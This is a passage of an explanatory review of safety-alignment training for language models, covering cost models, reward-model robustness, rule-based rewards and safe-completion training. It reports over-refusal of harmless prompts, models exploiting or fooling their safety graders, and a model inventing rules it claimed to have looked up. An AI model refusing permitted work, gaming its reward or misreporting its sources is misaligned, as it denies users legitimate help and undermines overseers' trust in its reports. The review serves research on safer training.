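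On purely harmful prompts, more than 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness rating, and the spread of ratings barely changed between 16 samples and 64. This is partly to be expected, since drawing more responses from the same distribution doesn't change its shape. A larger pool could still yield better training pairs, because the best of 64 responses should be at least as good as the best of 16. But when Huang and colleagues trained on both kinds of prompt at once, going from 16 samples to 64 left the model's helpfulness win rate at about 54%.

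Their explanation is that the prompt limits how helpful a safe response can be. If a user asks only for help with a crime, a safe response can offer almost no help, and sampling more responses mostly produces more refusals or more ways of complying.

The proposed remedy, preference dimensional expansion, changes the prompts. It first selects prompts on which the model's average helpfulness score falls below a threshold. A language model then merges each one with a request of a different kind and writes several variants. For example, it might combine a question about getting into a neighbour's flat with one about choosing a new lock. A response can then refuse the first part and still help with the second.

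The model being trained writes a set of responses to each variant. A variant survives only if some of them are safe and others unsafe. Among the survivors, the method picks the variant $v$ with the largest margin

$$M(v)=\max_{y\,\text{safe}} r_H(v,y)-\min_{y\,\text{unsafe}} r_H(v,y)$$

where $r_H(v,y)$ is the helpfulness score of response $y$. If the safe responses score 2 and 5 and the unsafe ones 1 and 4, the margin is $5-1=4$. The responses that scored 5 and 1 become the training pair.

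The preferred response in this pair is both safer and more helpful, so the two qualities don't conflict. One drawback is that the rejected response is the least helpful of the unsafe ones, so the training data leaves out the unsafe response that scored 4, which may contain more usable detail.

Huang and colleagues made 5,856 of these merged prompts and used them in place of the purely harmful ones. They trained a Llama 3 model on them together with UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The model gave harmless responses 96.5% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%, compared with 56.2% and 71.1% for ordinary DPO on the original prompts. Two competing methods came close on safety, at 94.0% and 95.0%, but their win rates were about 70%. In another experiment, the researchers kept 10,000 ordinary safety examples and added merged ones in increasing numbers, up to 5,000. The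 win rate rose to as much as 73% and the harmless rate stayed above 97%, although the total amount of training data also grew.

These large gains suggest that part of the apparent conflict between safety and helpfulness comes from the prompts developers choose. However, the evaluation did not test for over-refusal. Huang and colleagues measured harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, and helpfulness on general instructions. A model could do well on both and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program.

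### Objections to splitting the labels

The most practical objection is cost. People with some training must label each response for safety and rank each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety. Dai and colleagues tested about 200 candidate annotators and kept 70. When the safety policy changes, annotators must redo some of the labels, which Mu and colleagues describe as expensive and slow.

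Defenders can answer that the responses need to be sampled only once, and that AI can share the work. For PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 suggested labels with an analysis and carried out the first round of inspection. It agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, slightly more often than the human labellers did (83.8%). Separate labels may also save money later, because a developer who wants a stricter model can put more weight on the safety score, whereas a single label fixes the balance between safety and helpfulness when it is recorded. But AI labels carry risks. In Lyu and Rahmani's experiment, two ways of applying one policy with the same AI labeller produced models with different refusal rates.

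A second objection is that helpfulness and harmlessness are not independent. Dai and colleagues found in early consultations that labellers could struggle with these "artificially decoupled" dimensions, and they wrote two guides to explain the distinction. Even so, judgements of one dimension seem to affect judgements of the other. In another PKU-SafeRLHF pair, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains a method, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The labellers ranked the second as both less harmful and more helpful. If they had ignored safety when judging helpfulness, they would probably have ranked the first as more helpful. In BeaverTails, helpfulness seems to affect judgements of harmlessness, since a safe response with more advice counts as more harmless than a bare refusal.

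This objection matters less than it may seem, because two related questions are still worth asking separately if their answers sometimes differ. A single label loses the most information on pairs like the one about the serial killer. But because the two questions overlap, a developer who adds the two scores together may count some qualities twice.

People also disagree about what is harmful, and separating the labels does not resolve this. The BeaverTails guide lists encouraging users to join demonstrations under violence and incitement, and PKU-SafeRLHF classes organising an unauthorised, medium-sized protest as moderate harm. Developers elsewhere might regard both as ordinary politics. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the BeaverTails labellers had similar cultural backgrounds, which could narrow the range of preferences in the data. The boundary is unclear even under one policy. When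 Mu and colleagues compared automatic and human sorting of their prompts, people agreed with only 85% of the automatic decisions that a prompt should get full help.

A single label contains the same disagreements, though, and makes them harder to find. If responses are also labelled by category, a developer who rejects the rule about protests can find the affected responses and relabel only those.

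It may also be possible to learn safety from labels that mix it with personal taste. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that people want different things but all dislike unsafe behaviour, so they model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty $-K$ for anything unsafe. Suppose personal taste can add or subtract at most 5 points. Two responses can then differ by at most 10 points on taste, so if $K$ is greater than 10, everyone prefers any safe response to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited data of this kind would also rank safe behaviour above unsafe.

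The assumption fails for labellers who follow the BeaverTails helpfulness instructions, because those instructions require them to prefer a detailed plan for a crime. It also fits poorly with the LMArena votes that Movva and colleagues studied, where users tended to vote against refusals. Even where the assumption holds, the reward model learns labellers' other preferences along with their aversion to harm. When one group in a simulation supplied ten times as much data as the rest, the reward model overrated whatever that group wanted.

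To get around this, Lin and Brown use the mixed preferences to learn a range of behaviours, all of which should be safe if the assumption holds, and then train a controller to combine them for a new task. This greatly reduced safety violations in simulated control tasks without separate safety labels. Their only test resembling a language model was preliminary, so the method is still unproven for chat assistants.

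## Training a model to score safety alone

Reinforcement learning needs a safety score for responses that nobody has labelled. An ordinary reward model can't fully supply it, because its scores show which of two responses is better but not whether either is acceptable. Dai and colleagues therefore trained a cost model, which scores each response for harmfulness. A positive score means the response is unsafe, and a negative score means it is safe. The more harmful of two responses should score higher, even when both are unsafe.

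### How the cost model learns

Dai and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, a pretrained language model the same size as the one they wanted to make safer. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the cost $C(y)$ of response $y$ to a given prompt.

Each training example is a pair of responses with a harmlessness ranking and two safety labels. The more harmful response is $y_w$ and the other is $y_l$. The label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one. The loss for the pair is

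$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

The first term is the usual reward-model ranking loss, with "more harmful" in place of "better". It shrinks as the cost of the more harmful response rises relative to the cost of the other. The other two terms apply to each response separately, and shrink as the costs of harmful responses move above zero and those of harmless responses move below it.

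Suppose the model scores a harmful response at +2 and a harmless one at −1. The gap is 3, so the ranking term is $-\log\sigma(3)=0.049$. The harmful response adds $-\log\sigma(2)=0.127$ and the harmless one adds $-\log\sigma(1)=0.313$, for a total of 0.489. If both scores rise by 3, to +5 and +2, the ranking term is still 0.049, but the harmless response now has the wrong sign and adds 2.127, which raises the total to about 2.18. An ordinary reward model is trained only on the ranking term, so its loss would be the same for both pairs of scores.

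The safety terms fit within the Bradley-Terry model. They can be read as comparing each response with an imaginary response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the line between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Under Bradley-Terry, a response $y$ is judged more harmful than $y_0$ with probability $\sigma(C(y)-0)=\sigma(C(y))$ and less harmful with probability $\sigma(-C(y))$. The safety terms use the first probability for harmful responses and the second for harmless ones. In the example, the model therefore learns from three comparisons: harmful against harmless, harmful against borderline, and borderline against harmless. Nobody has to write the borderline response, because the loss uses only its cost.

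The fixed zero also makes costs comparable between prompts. An ordinary reward model may score responses to two wordings of a request on different scales, but a cost of +2 should mean about an 88% chance of an unsafe label for any prompt.

One weakness is that the rankings and the safety labels have to share a scale. Labellers agree more readily on safety labels than on rankings, so a gap of 2 points may imply too much confidence in a ranking and too little in a label. From the second round of training, Dai and colleagues also discouraged extreme scores by adding a penalty of 0.01 times the average squared score.

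### What an error rate of 15% means

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds, with these results on test data:

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more harmful response has the higher cost | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| The cost is on the correct side of zero | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

Ranking accuracy barely changed, but safety classification accuracy fell by about ten points after the first round, probably because the researchers added harder prompts from the second round onward. A cost model trained and tested on a balanced mix from all three rounds classified 85.83% of responses correctly, so about 15% is a better estimate of the error rate than the first round's 4%.

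Some of the cost model's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, since a batch could pass inspection with a few wrong labels. A cost model that is right 85% of the time may be about as reliable as a single labeller.

A cost model's mistakes can do more damage than a labeller's, because training moves the language model towards whatever scores well. Suppose 20 of 100 responses to a prompt are harmful, and the cost model misjudges 15% of the harmful responses and 15% of the harmless ones. It passes 68 harmless responses and 3 harmful ones, so about 4% of the responses it passes are harmful. But if those 3 contain the detailed instructions the user asked for, a helpfulness reward model may rank them at the top, and choosing the most helpful response that passed would then select a harmful one.

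*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses this interaction in systems that sample several responses, filter them for safety and return the one with the highest reward. Its bound limits how much selection can amplify the filter's errors but does not remove unsafe responses that the filter lets through.

Reinforcement learning can amplify errors in a similar way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into the true acceptability $q$ of a response and a spurious feature $f$ that happened to go with approval in the training data. With $\alpha$ as the weight on the true part, the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to

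$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha q+(1-\alpha)f}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose the spurious feature gives an unsafe response a net advantage of 0.2 points over a safe one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the unsafe response against the safe one by about 7. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it multiplies them by about 55. A small error in the score can become a large error in behaviour, and the effect depends on how hard the developer optimises.

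*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ranking accuracy on a test set counts every wrong ranking as equally bad, although some do no harm to training and a few even help. The paper proposes measures that weight errors by their effect on training. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Training can still produce good results with an error rate of 15%. After three rounds, human labellers judged 2.45% of the trained model's responses harmful, compared with 53.08% for the starting model. Each round brought new labels for the latest model's responses, which probably helped because the researchers could then correct the cost model where the language model had begun to exploit it.

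### Why a safety classifier is a weaker signal

A simpler design drops the ranking and trains a classifier on the safe and unsafe labels alone. Dai and colleagues tried this, using the classifier's raw scores as the cost. The resulting language model improved much less in harmlessness than the one trained with the ranking, as judged by GPT-4. This evidence is limited to one comparison on a 7B model.

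This is probably because a classifier doesn't learn to rank unsafe responses. For example, it only has to classify both responses about breaking into a government database as unsafe. If their scores are similar, the language model gets little reward for moving from the more detailed response to the less detailed one, even though this may be a step towards a safe response.

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*. Classifiers tend to produce probabilities close to 0 or 1, so most changes in a response hardly affect the score. Models that reason about a policy before judging can instead produce probabilities that are too similar to guide training. The point about classifiers applies less directly to Dai and colleagues' experiment, which used raw scores, because these don't flatten out as probabilities do.

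Jiang and colleagues also combine classification with ranking, but their model reads the safety rules along with the conversation. The ranking data pairs a lenient version of a rule with a strict one. For example, a lenient rule on violence might ban only the most severe content, while a strict one also bans milder content. The score is meant to depend on the strictness of the rule as well as the content of the response. A language model wrote the rules, and the researchers kept a pair only if they were 95% confident that more than 95% of the responses breaking the lenient rule also broke the strict one. They checked 100 of these pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order in 85.

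This method needs no new human labels when a policy changes, which would partly answer the objection about cost. But the model's F1 score, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms, was 94.6% on one benchmark with configurable safety rules and 75.8% on another. A developer would therefore still need to test it on their own policy.

### Accuracy by dimension and category

An overall accuracy figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a test set has ten harm categories of equal size. If a cost model is wrong on 10% of responses in nine categories and 60% in the tenth, its overall error rate is only 15%, even though it does worse than chance in the tenth. Each category should therefore have its own accuracy figure. It also helps to count harmful responses scored below zero separately from harmless ones scored above zero, because the first error encourages unsafe compliance and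 the second encourages over-refusal.

The same problem arises when a developer wants to reuse a general reward model for safety. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what such models had learned about six qualities, including harmlessness, helpfulness and correctness. They froze each reward model, took its internal representation at the end of a response, and trained a simple classifier to predict a label for a given quality from it. If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains information about that quality.

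Accuracy in distinguishing harmless from harmful responses ranged from 54.5% to 90.9%. A model's average over all six qualities was a poor guide to its accuracy on harmlessness. UltraRM-13B and GPM-Gemma-2B had similar averages (74.4% and 74.6%) but scored 54.5% and 74.0% on harmlessness. No model ranked near the top on every quality. Another, unrelated model also scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness, which suggests that the classifiers for both models were giving every response the more common label. If so, they had detected almost nothing about harm. Results from any such test should include the accuracy of always choosing the more common label.

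Huo and colleagues then trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to tune the same language model. For every quality, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the language model's win rate was above 0.8. More training data could have improved both, so the correlation may be weaker among reward models that differ in other ways. The method also shows only that information about harm is present, but the final score may not use it, so a developer should also check the score on labelled responses.

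Huo and colleagues used the representations in another way, grouping them by label and measuring how far each new response lay from the nearest group. A large distance suggests that the reward model is scoring something unfamiliar. Leaving such responses out of training raised the language model's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while leaving out the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. The experiment concerned general quality rather than safety, but the same check might catch some responses that exploit a cost model's errors.

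### Stability when the wording changes

If a scorer reacts to wording, training can pass that reaction on to the language model. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models for such reactions using pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which a reward model has to prefer the better of two responses. It alters the pairs in 28 ways that should not change the correct choice, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and text that people use to get around a model's refusals.

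A reward model with standard training chose correctly on 84.6% of the original safety pairs and 75.3% of the altered ones. Paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 11.8 points on safety, compared with 5 to 7 points on chat and reasoning. Among seven leading reward models that output a score, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy. They paraphrased each training response and penalised the reward model for scoring the two versions differently:

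$$\big(r(x,y)-s^{*}\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s^{*}$ is the human score, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase and $\alpha$ is 10. If a response scores 3.0 and its paraphrase 2.5, the second term adds 2.5 to the loss. The new model's accuracy on safety pairs fell by 3.9 points under paraphrase, compared with 11.8 for the standard model. But its accuracy on the original safety pairs dropped to 78.9%, and on the altered ones it was 73.1%, lower than the standard model's 75.3%. The researchers suggest that accuracy was lower because the training data had no dedicated safety examples, so the remedy may work better for a model trained on safety labels. Consistency isn't useful without accuracy, since a model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly consistent.

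Rewording can weaken a scorer's preference without reversing it. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested for this by comparing the Bradley-Terry probability of the correct choice before and after each of ten changes. They divided the average fall by its standard deviation, then randomly reversed the signs of the individual differences many times to see how often chance alone would produce a fall as large. By their count, 21 of 26 reward models failed on chat pairs. Replacing words with synonyms and translating the responses caused the most trouble. Preferences were about as fragile on safety pairs as on chat pairs, and much more stable on mathematics and code.

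Zang and colleagues found that a reward model's fragility also affects the language models trained with it. With each of ten reward models, they trained one language model on clean data and another on data with altered prompts and responses. The more fragile the reward model, the worse the language model trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This probably overstates the relationship for a typical reward model, because they chose five of the least fragile models and five of the most fragile. They tested only general conversation.

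More recent models still have the problem. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, gave reward models four responses in different styles and three wordings of the prompt. The most accurate model put the four responses in the same order for all three wordings only 57.95% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model asked to rank the responses directly, was almost as accurate on pairs (69.77% against 69.97%) but kept the same order only 16.34% of the time. The test is strict, since one swap between the middle two responses counts as a failure. Its safety prompts are all harmless, so it measures how well a model matches responses to a requested style, not how well it recognises harm. But it shows that two scorers with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency.

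All three benchmarks compare responses with one another, but a cost model must also give each response a score with the correct sign. A paraphrase that lowers a score from +0.2 to −0.1 changes whether the response is classed as safe, while a larger fall from +6 to +3 does not. A developer can test for these changes by rewording the prompt and the response separately and counting how often the sign changes.

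### Looking inside the scorer

A scorer can pass these tests and still rely on the wrong evidence. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked directly at what evidence scorers use. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety preferences, then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, ideally each with a recognisable meaning. Theirs had 16,384 features and used 64 at a time.

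To find the features related to safety, the researchers added up each feature's activity over all the preferred responses ($h^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h^-$), and calculated

$$\frac{h^+-h^-}{h^++h^-+C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^++h^-$ over all features. It keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. With totals of 40 and 10 and a $C$ of 25, the score is $30/75=0.4$. GPT-4o then read examples of the highest-scoring features and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The 32 features with a rating of 5 went into the next stage. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's rating matched a person's more than 80% of the time.

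The top feature, number 1472, scored 0.59. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. That is odd, because a positive score means the feature is more active in the preferred responses, which should be the safer ones. Perhaps it activates when text discusses harm, as good refusals often do. Such descriptions are useful leads, but they need to be checked against examples.

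Shi and colleagues tested the 32 features by using them to choose which training labels to change. They gave each pair a score for how much more strongly the preferred response showed the safe features than the rejected one did. Then they either reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs or removed the lowest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models. These are the RewardBench scores for their 3B model:

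| Change to the training data | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| 0.5% of labels reversed at random | 94.73 | 90.22 |
| 0.5% reversed using the features | 86.89 | 90.78 |
| 5% reversed at random | 93.92 | 84.64 |
| 5% reversed using the features | 75.14 | 90.50 |
| 4% of pairs removed at random | 94.32 | 92.74 |
| 4% removed using the features | 96.46 | 90.86 |

Reversing the labels of about 500 pairs chosen by their features damaged safety far more than reversing about 5,000 at random. The chat score didn't fall, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the damage. The large and specific effect is also good evidence that these features affect the model's safety judgements.

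The evidence for cleaning is weaker. Removing 4% of pairs raised the safety score by 1.6 points in the 3B model and 1.9 in a 1B model. Reversing 0.5% of labels at random, which should not help, raised the 1B model's score by 0.9, so part of the gain from cleaning could be due to chance. Removing more than 4% brought no further improvement, perhaps because it also discarded rare borderline cases. A developer with limited time might do better to recheck by hand the few hundred pairs with the strongest safety signal, since errors there do the most damage.

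## Scoring safety with written rules

A cost model learns from labelled examples what its developer counts as unsafe, and the labels go out of date when the policy changes. A developer can instead write the policy as rules and have a language model check each response against them during training. Mu and colleagues built such a system, called rule-based rewards. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used it since the launch of GPT-4.

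### From a policy to a number

The experimental policies covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigned each kind of request one of three response types. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for users who talk about harming themselves, is more empathetic and gently encourages them to seek help. The third type, compliance, is a full answer.

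Language models are more accurate when they answer a narrow question about a response than when they rate it against a long policy. Mu and colleagues therefore broke the policy into 21 propositions that are each true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" and "contains disallowed content". For each proposition, a grader model reads the response with a description of the policy and a few examples, and answers yes or no. The system records the probability the grader gives to "yes", so a doubtful case might count as 0.6 and a clear one as 0.98. The grader was a model trained only for helpfulness, because it was more precise at spotting disallowed content.

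Ranking rules then determine which propositions should hold for each response type and sort responses into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is ideal where the policy requires a hard refusal and unacceptable where it requires compliance. A refusal that scolds the user ranks below a plain one. To estimate how likely a response is to belong to a class, the system multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define the class, then rescales the five results to add up to one. If the ideal class required only an apology (probability 0.9) and a statement of inability (0.8), its value before rescaling would be 0.72.

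The rule score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, and the system adds it to the score from the helpfulness reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the response, $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpfulness score, each $\phi_i$ is the probability of a proposition or class, and $w_i$ is its weight. Hard refusals have 20 weights, soft refusals have 23 and compliance has 18.

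To set the weights, the researchers needed responses whose correct order they already knew. A language model wrote four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for a hard refusal, it wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with disallowed content. The rules determined the order, so nobody had to rank the responses. The only human labels were the researchers' own, on 518 responses, and they used these to improve the grader's instructions.

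For two responses where $c_a$ should rank above $c_b$, the fitting procedure minimises a hinge loss:

$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

Suppose the helpfulness model gives an ideal refusal a score of 0.2 and a disallowed answer a score of 1.0. Without any rule scores, the loss is $1+1.0-0.2=1.8$. If the rules add 1.0 to the refusal's score and subtract 1.5 from the disallowed answer's, the totals are 1.2 and −0.5. The expression is then $1-0.5-1.2=-0.7$, so the loss is zero.

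Under the hinge loss, a pair stops affecting the weights once the right response leads by at least 1 point. The Bradley-Terry loss never quite reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the scores apart. The hinge loss suits OpenAI's aim of enforcing the safety ranking while changing the total reward no more than necessary. This leaves the helpfulness model some influence over matters such as writing style. When the researchers set the weights by hand instead, the trained models generally over-refused more often.

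With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. Developers can therefore change the policy by editing the rules and refitting the weights, with little or no relabelling. The rules also penalise the model whenever it refuses a harmless prompt in training, which avoids the over-refusal that Mu and colleagues' human data caused when it lacked low-ranked refusals.

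### Results for three models

Mu and colleagues compared a model trained only for helpfulness, one also trained with human safety data (the repaired set), and one trained with rules in place of that data. The evaluators were members of the research team who knew the policy well but didn't know which model had written each response. They labelled 283 of the prompts as calling for compliance and 70 as calling for a hard refusal.

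| Model | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% |
| Human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% |
| Rules | 97.27% | 97.01% |

The model trained with rules was slightly less safe than the one trained on human safety data, but it avoided most of that model's over-refusal. For example, when a user asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the model trained on human data refused, while the one trained with rules answered. The three models scored between 74.4% and 75.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so training with rules reduced general ability little, if at all.

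A safety percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of the prompts were harmful. The helpfulness-only model looks fairly safe in the first row because four out of five prompts were harmless and gave it little opportunity to do harm. If all its unsafe responses were to the 70 harmful prompts, it failed on roughly three in ten of those. Results on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, support this estimate. The researchers used a moderation model to select 790 unsafe prompts and sampled five responses to each. The share of responses that were not unsafe was 69.34% for the helpfulness-only model, 99.82% for the one trained on human safety data and 96.03% for the one trained with rules.

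Scores also depend on the judge. Those WildChat figures come from the rule grader, whereas Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, scored the helpfulness-only model at 85.67% on the same prompts.

### How far to trust the grader

The quality of the rewards depends on the grader, and Mu and colleagues tested four sizes of model on their 518 labelled responses:

| Grader | Approximate compute relative to the largest | Average accuracy |
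|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.78% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.05% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.84% |
| Large | 100% | 93.63% |

The extra-small grader did worse than random guessing. Even the large grader's score may be slightly too high, because the researchers had tuned its instructions by hand on labelled responses from this set.

The averages also hide large differences between propositions. The medium grader was 97.67% accurate on threatening language but only 29.07% accurate on whether a response stated an inability to comply. The small grader was 94.41% accurate on that second proposition. The large grader was least accurate (82.90%) on whether a response fully answered the request. A developer who switches to a bigger grader can't assume it will be more accurate on every proposition.

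Poor graders mainly caused over-refusal. With larger graders, the trained model refused fewer harmless prompts and its safety stayed about the same. Ranking errors were also more common on prompts that called for compliance. The extra-small grader ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 32.67% of comparisons on these prompts, compared with 5.18% on prompts that called for a hard refusal. With the large grader, these rates were 1.52% and 0.28%. A grader can probably recognise a short refusal easily, but it needs some understanding of the subject to judge whether an answer is complete.

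In one evaluation, Mu and colleagues ran an automated test on 1,338 internal prompts, using the same propositions that had supplied the training reward. If the model had learned to produce unsafe text that the grader fails to detect, the test would also fail to detect it.

The researchers accept that the training reward and the test may share errors, but reply that the prompts were different, that the test used simple yes-or-no thresholds instead of the fitted weights, and that the grader was accurate on the labelled set. They also ran the human evaluation and used outside judges. The WildChat results give some support to this defence. The grader's figure was 0.84 points higher than Llama Guard's for the model trained with rules, and 1.06 points higher for the model trained on human safety data, which had never trained against the grader. If the model trained with rules had learned to fool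 the grader, its gap should have been the larger of the two.

The human evaluation is less reassuring. If all the unsafe responses from the model trained with rules were to the 70 harmful prompts, it failed on about 14% of them, compared with the 4% failure rate the grader measured on WildChat. The 14% estimate is based on only nine or ten responses, so it justifies little more than collecting more human judgements.

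### Sparrow's rules and later descendants

Judging one rule at a time is older than OpenAI's system. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a chat model called Sparrow on 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Each participant saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and reported whether it had. The researchers trained a rule reward model to predict these reports. It took both the rule and the conversation as input, so a single model could cover all 23 rules.

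To test whether specific rules helped, the researchers had raters judge whether conversations broke any of the specific harm rules and whether the same conversations broke one general rule against harmful statements. Agreement between raters was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given the specific rules also did better than a general one. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, it scored the violation higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the general classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. This is good evidence in favour of narrow questions, because both classifiers learned from the same annotations.

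Specific rules leave gaps. When participants looked for harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no rule covered. Sparrow also failed to improve on several rules, including those against stereotypes and insults. Glaese and colleagues think this is partly because they had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being.

Sparrow's training reward added a preference score to the average of the rule scores. Because the average covered 23 rules, breaking one rule with certainty lowered it by only about 4 percentage points before the researchers rescaled it. OpenAI instead used fitted weights, so disallowed content can count for far more than a missing apology. OpenAI also needed much less human labelling, with 518 labelled responses compared with Sparrow's more than 14,000 annotated conversations.

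OpenAI lists two drawbacks of its version. Rules work poorly for subjective qualities, such as how good an essay is, and having a model do the checking reduces human oversight and can amplify the model's biases.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a recent reward of this kind for a model that looks up safety rules before it answers. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. On a prompt that is only sensitive, a safe response earns 0.5 and compliance earns 1.0, so the model scores lower if it refuses. The model sometimes invented rules and presented them as ones it had looked up, so such responses receive a total reward of zero. *RUBAS* (2026) extends the approach to agents that use tools and bases the reward on rubrics.

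### Judging the response instead of the request

Rule-based rewards still depend on first sorting each request by the type of response it should get, since that type determines which rules apply. Some requests don't fit any type well. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to either comply or refuse. Two prompts asked for the same technical figures for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one worded a little more suspiciously, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

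Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, bases the safety judgement on the model's response. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, presents it as the next step after rule-based rewards. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. Under the old version, the model refused if the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing. Under the new version, the test is whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not with instructions.

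Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model reads the relevant policy and chooses between a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. It then writes out its reasoning and response. The researchers filter out unsafe examples and train the new model on the rest, with the policy text removed from the prompt so that the model learns to apply the policy from memory.

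The second stage is reinforcement learning, where two reward models score each response from 0 to 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 if the response complies with the policy, 0 if it commits a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly by explaining a refusal and suggesting something safer. The reward is their product:

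$$r=h\cdot s$$

Some invented scores show how this works for a request that could be innocent or harmful:

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Overview with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Safe overview with alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

If the helpfulness and safety scores are added, a high helpfulness score can outweigh a poor safety score. Multiplying them prevents this when the safety score is zero, so the dangerous instructions earn no reward however useful they are. The bare refusal earns little, so training encourages better responses.

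Like the ranking in a cost model, the graded penalty counts a bad violation more heavily than a slight one. The drawback is that a response with a minor violation can earn a higher reward than a safe one. If the second response had scored 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, its reward of 0.70 would have exceeded that of the safe overview. The result therefore depends heavily on how low the safety model scores borderline content.

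### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment with two models that differed only in the kind of safety training they received. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those two differ in their data, design and general ability, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, four times per prompt.

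In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear. Safety was about the same on benign and malicious prompts overall, with a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking showed larger gains over o3, with 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Some of that difference probably comes from GPT-5 being a stronger model.

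The researchers measured helpfulness only on safe responses. It rose most on malicious prompts, by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point by adding such advice to its refusals. Because the training reward favours this kind of indirect help, the improvement is weak evidence that the model helps more people with legitimate needs.

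The human evaluation is more persuasive because the reviewers were outsiders who didn't see OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity in the controlled experiment, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

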